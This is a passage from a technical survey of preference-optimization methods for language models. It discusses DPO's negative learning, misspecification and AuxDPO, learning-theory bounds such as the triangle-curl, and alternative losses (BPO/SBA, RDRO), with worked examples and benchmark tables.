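The likelihoods alone can't show how much of a change comes from raising preferred responses and how much from lowering rejected ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate the two by looking back from the end of training. They collect the final model's answers to held-out prompts, which they call *endpoints*. At each earlier checkpoint they calculate the product

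$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$ is one part of the training loss. If the product is positive, a small step on that part makes the final answers more likely. Gradients add, so the products for the two parts sum to the product for the whole loss. In checks on DPO and a reinforcement-learning method, these estimates closely matched the actual effect of one step.

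The researchers first tested a method for removing unwanted information that trains only on negatives. Its updates consistently moved two small Llama models toward their final answers, although no positive examples specified those answers. When Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, however, the positive half of DPO accounted for the movement toward the model's answers to similar prompts, and the negative half had no clear effect of this kind.

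For prompts from another dataset, the positive half at first moved the model toward its final answers while the negative half moved it away, but later in training these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that sample from the current policy, the negative updates offset the positive ones without consistently moving the model toward its endpoints.

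We would expect the late reversal if the model's final answers to unfamiliar prompts had moved away from the preferred responses. The endpoints are where training finished, whether or not the answers are good, so a positive product measures influence on the outcome, not improvement. Wang and colleagues also used their findings to vary the strength of the negative updates during training, which improved results on preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

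### Models that cannot represent the reward

Under a judge who follows a reward, the sampler drops out of DPO's ideal target. It returns when the model cannot represent that target. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then chooses the scores that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true preference}\,\|\,\text{preference implied by the scores}\big).$$

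Here $n_{\text{pair}}$ is how often a particular pair of responses appears in the data. If the model can match every preference, all the terms reach zero together and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the model fits the most frequent comparisons more closely, which makes it fit the rest less well.

Their example has three answers with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each the same probability. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make the best answer more likely than the worst only by making the middle answer less likely than the worst. The table gives the exact results at $\beta=1$ with unlimited comparisons.

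| Pairs in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Middle against worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Best against middle | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Best against worst | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
| All three equally often | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

When the data compare only the middle and worst answers, DPO correctly learns that the middle one is better. The restriction then makes the best answer less likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference. Gopalan and colleagues study large values of $\beta$, where a linear approximation to the policy is accurate, but in this example the reversal occurs at every $\beta$.

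Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model avoids this failure. It maximizes the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty, so the frequency of each comparison no longer matters. With the same restricted policy and $\beta=1$, it gives the best answer a probability of 0.66 and reaches an average reward of 2.42. The usual claim that DPO and reinforcement learning lead to the same policy therefore holds only if the model can represent the reward.

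Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the score of each response in the dataset. These numbers are meant to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. The method applies a penalty when they also account for anything that would affect the reinforcement-learning solution near the reference policy.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the benchmark itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

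The correction may not work for the reason given. A large model has far more parameters than its dataset has responses, so the gradients of those responses can be linearly independent. If they are, enforcing the constraint exactly would make every added number zero and reduce the method to ordinary DPO. The benefit would then depend on how loosely the penalty enforces the constraint.

### What the theory can guarantee

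A larger model doesn't help if the judge's preferences don't follow any reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this problem separately from the limits of the model and the data. Let $\ell(y,y')$ be the log odds that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. If these are differences between rewards, then for any three responses

$$\ell(y_1,y_2)+\ell(y_2,y_3)+\ell(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

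Preferences can violate this equation even when they have a consistent order. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, a single reward requires A to beat C 94% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, the sum is $\log 4$ instead of zero.

Wills and colleagues define the *triangle-curl*, $\mathcal{I}$, as the average square of this sum over three responses drawn independently from the sampler. They prove that the lowest DPO loss any scores can reach is at most $\mathcal{I}/24$ above the lowest loss of an unrestricted preference predictor. For the earlier cycle, in which each of three answers beats the next 80% of the time, $\mathcal{I}$ is about 3.84 if the sampler draws each answer equally often. The bound is therefore 0.16. The true excess is 0.13, and a larger model cannot remove it.

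They also bound the excess loss after training on $n$ comparisons. Their bound adds a term for what the network cannot represent, the triangle-curl term, and two terms for limited data. One of the data terms grows with the flexibility of the network. With 95% confidence, the other is

$$2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest score the model allows. With 60,000 comparisons and $B=5$, this term alone is about 0.11, a large amount for a loss that starts at 0.69. The theorem covers networks simpler than the transformers behind language models, and it excludes a judge who is always certain.

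Wills and colleagues use the loss to bound *contextual preference accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. An excess of 0.11 allows a shortfall of up to 47 percentage points, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point requires an excess of no more than 0.00005.

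A policy can have high accuracy on this measure and still give bad answers. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can lose probability while their odds move in the right direction. In the example with the repeated phrase, the policy has the best possible accuracy on A and B but answers C almost every time.

### Other losses with known optima

Since finite training rarely reaches the optimum, developers can also change how a loss behaves on the way there. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* does this with Bregman preference optimization (BPO), a family of losses for pairs. Let $g=f(x,y^+)-f(x,y^-)$ and $R=e^{-g}$. For any smooth, strictly convex function $h$, the loss is

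$$h'(R)\,R-h(R)-h'(1/R).$$

Every choice of $h$ has the same optimum as DPO, provided the model can represent it, and one choice gives DPO itself. The choices differ in how strongly they push on each pair. DPO pushes the gap $g$ up with weight $\sigma(-g)$. The variant that performed best, SBA, uses

$$\frac{e^{-(1+\lambda)g}+e^{\lambda g}}{4},$$

where $\lambda$ is adjustable.

In the two-answer example, the upward and downward pushes balance at a gap of $\log 4$ under either loss, because A wins four times as many pairs as B but each pair it wins has a quarter of the weight. The weights for pairs won by A and B are 0.2 and 0.8 with DPO, and about 1.02 and 4.06 with SBA at $\lambda=1$.

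When the judge always prefers A, DPO's weight falls to 0.007 at a gap of 5, while SBA's grows to 37. SBA therefore drives the gap toward infinity much faster, so the shared optimum offers little protection in datasets that compare each pair only once.

SBA nevertheless did best on a dialogue task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its responses beat the dataset's preferred ones 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and were more varied. The other three variants scored between 48.5% and 51.0%. The win rates on this task are all multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 test prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, BPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 53.7% to 55.9%. That experiment used SimPO's score, which has no reference model, so its target differed from DPO's.

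Takahashi and colleagues change the ratio that the model learns. Their method, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), uses source labels and assumes that the reference is a mixture of the positive and negative distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=\alpha\,p^++(1-\alpha)\,q.$$

The ratio $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can then never exceed $1/\alpha$, whereas $p^+/q$ has no upper bound. RDRO trains $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to match $\log(p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so its target is $p^+$. It stops raising the probability of a positive response once that probability reaches $1/\alpha$ times its value under the reference model. An earlier method, direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), has the same target but models $p^+/q$. Its loss had to be changed to keep training stable, and the change removed the guarantee of reaching $p^+$.

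RDRO's target can differ from DPO's. Suppose the reference is split evenly between A and B, the positives favour A by 4 to 1, the negatives favour B by 4 to 1, and $\alpha=0.5$. The mixture assumption then holds, so RDRO's target odds are 4 to 1 for A. DPO at $\beta=1$ has target odds of 16 to 1 because it compares the positives with the negatives directly. If the negatives are evenly split instead, the mixture assumption fails and RDRO reaches only about 2.1 to 1.

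Takahashi and colleagues prove that RDRO's estimation error shrinks with more data, with a much better constant than DDRO's. But they measure the error as the squared difference between probabilities. A 200-word answer may have a probability below $10^{-80}$, so this error is close to zero even for an untrained policy. Their experiments, which compare RDRO with DDRO and KTO, provide stronger evidence. KTO also learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for two datasets.

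| | KTO | DDRO | RDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, one response per prompt | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | – |
| Llama 8B, both responses | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen 3B, one response per prompt | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | – |
| Qwen 3B, both responses | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |

RDRO had its clearest advantage when each prompt came with only one response, a kind of data ordinary DPO cannot use. When both responses were available, RDRO did no better than DDRO on Llama 8B and clearly worse than DPO on Qwen 3B.
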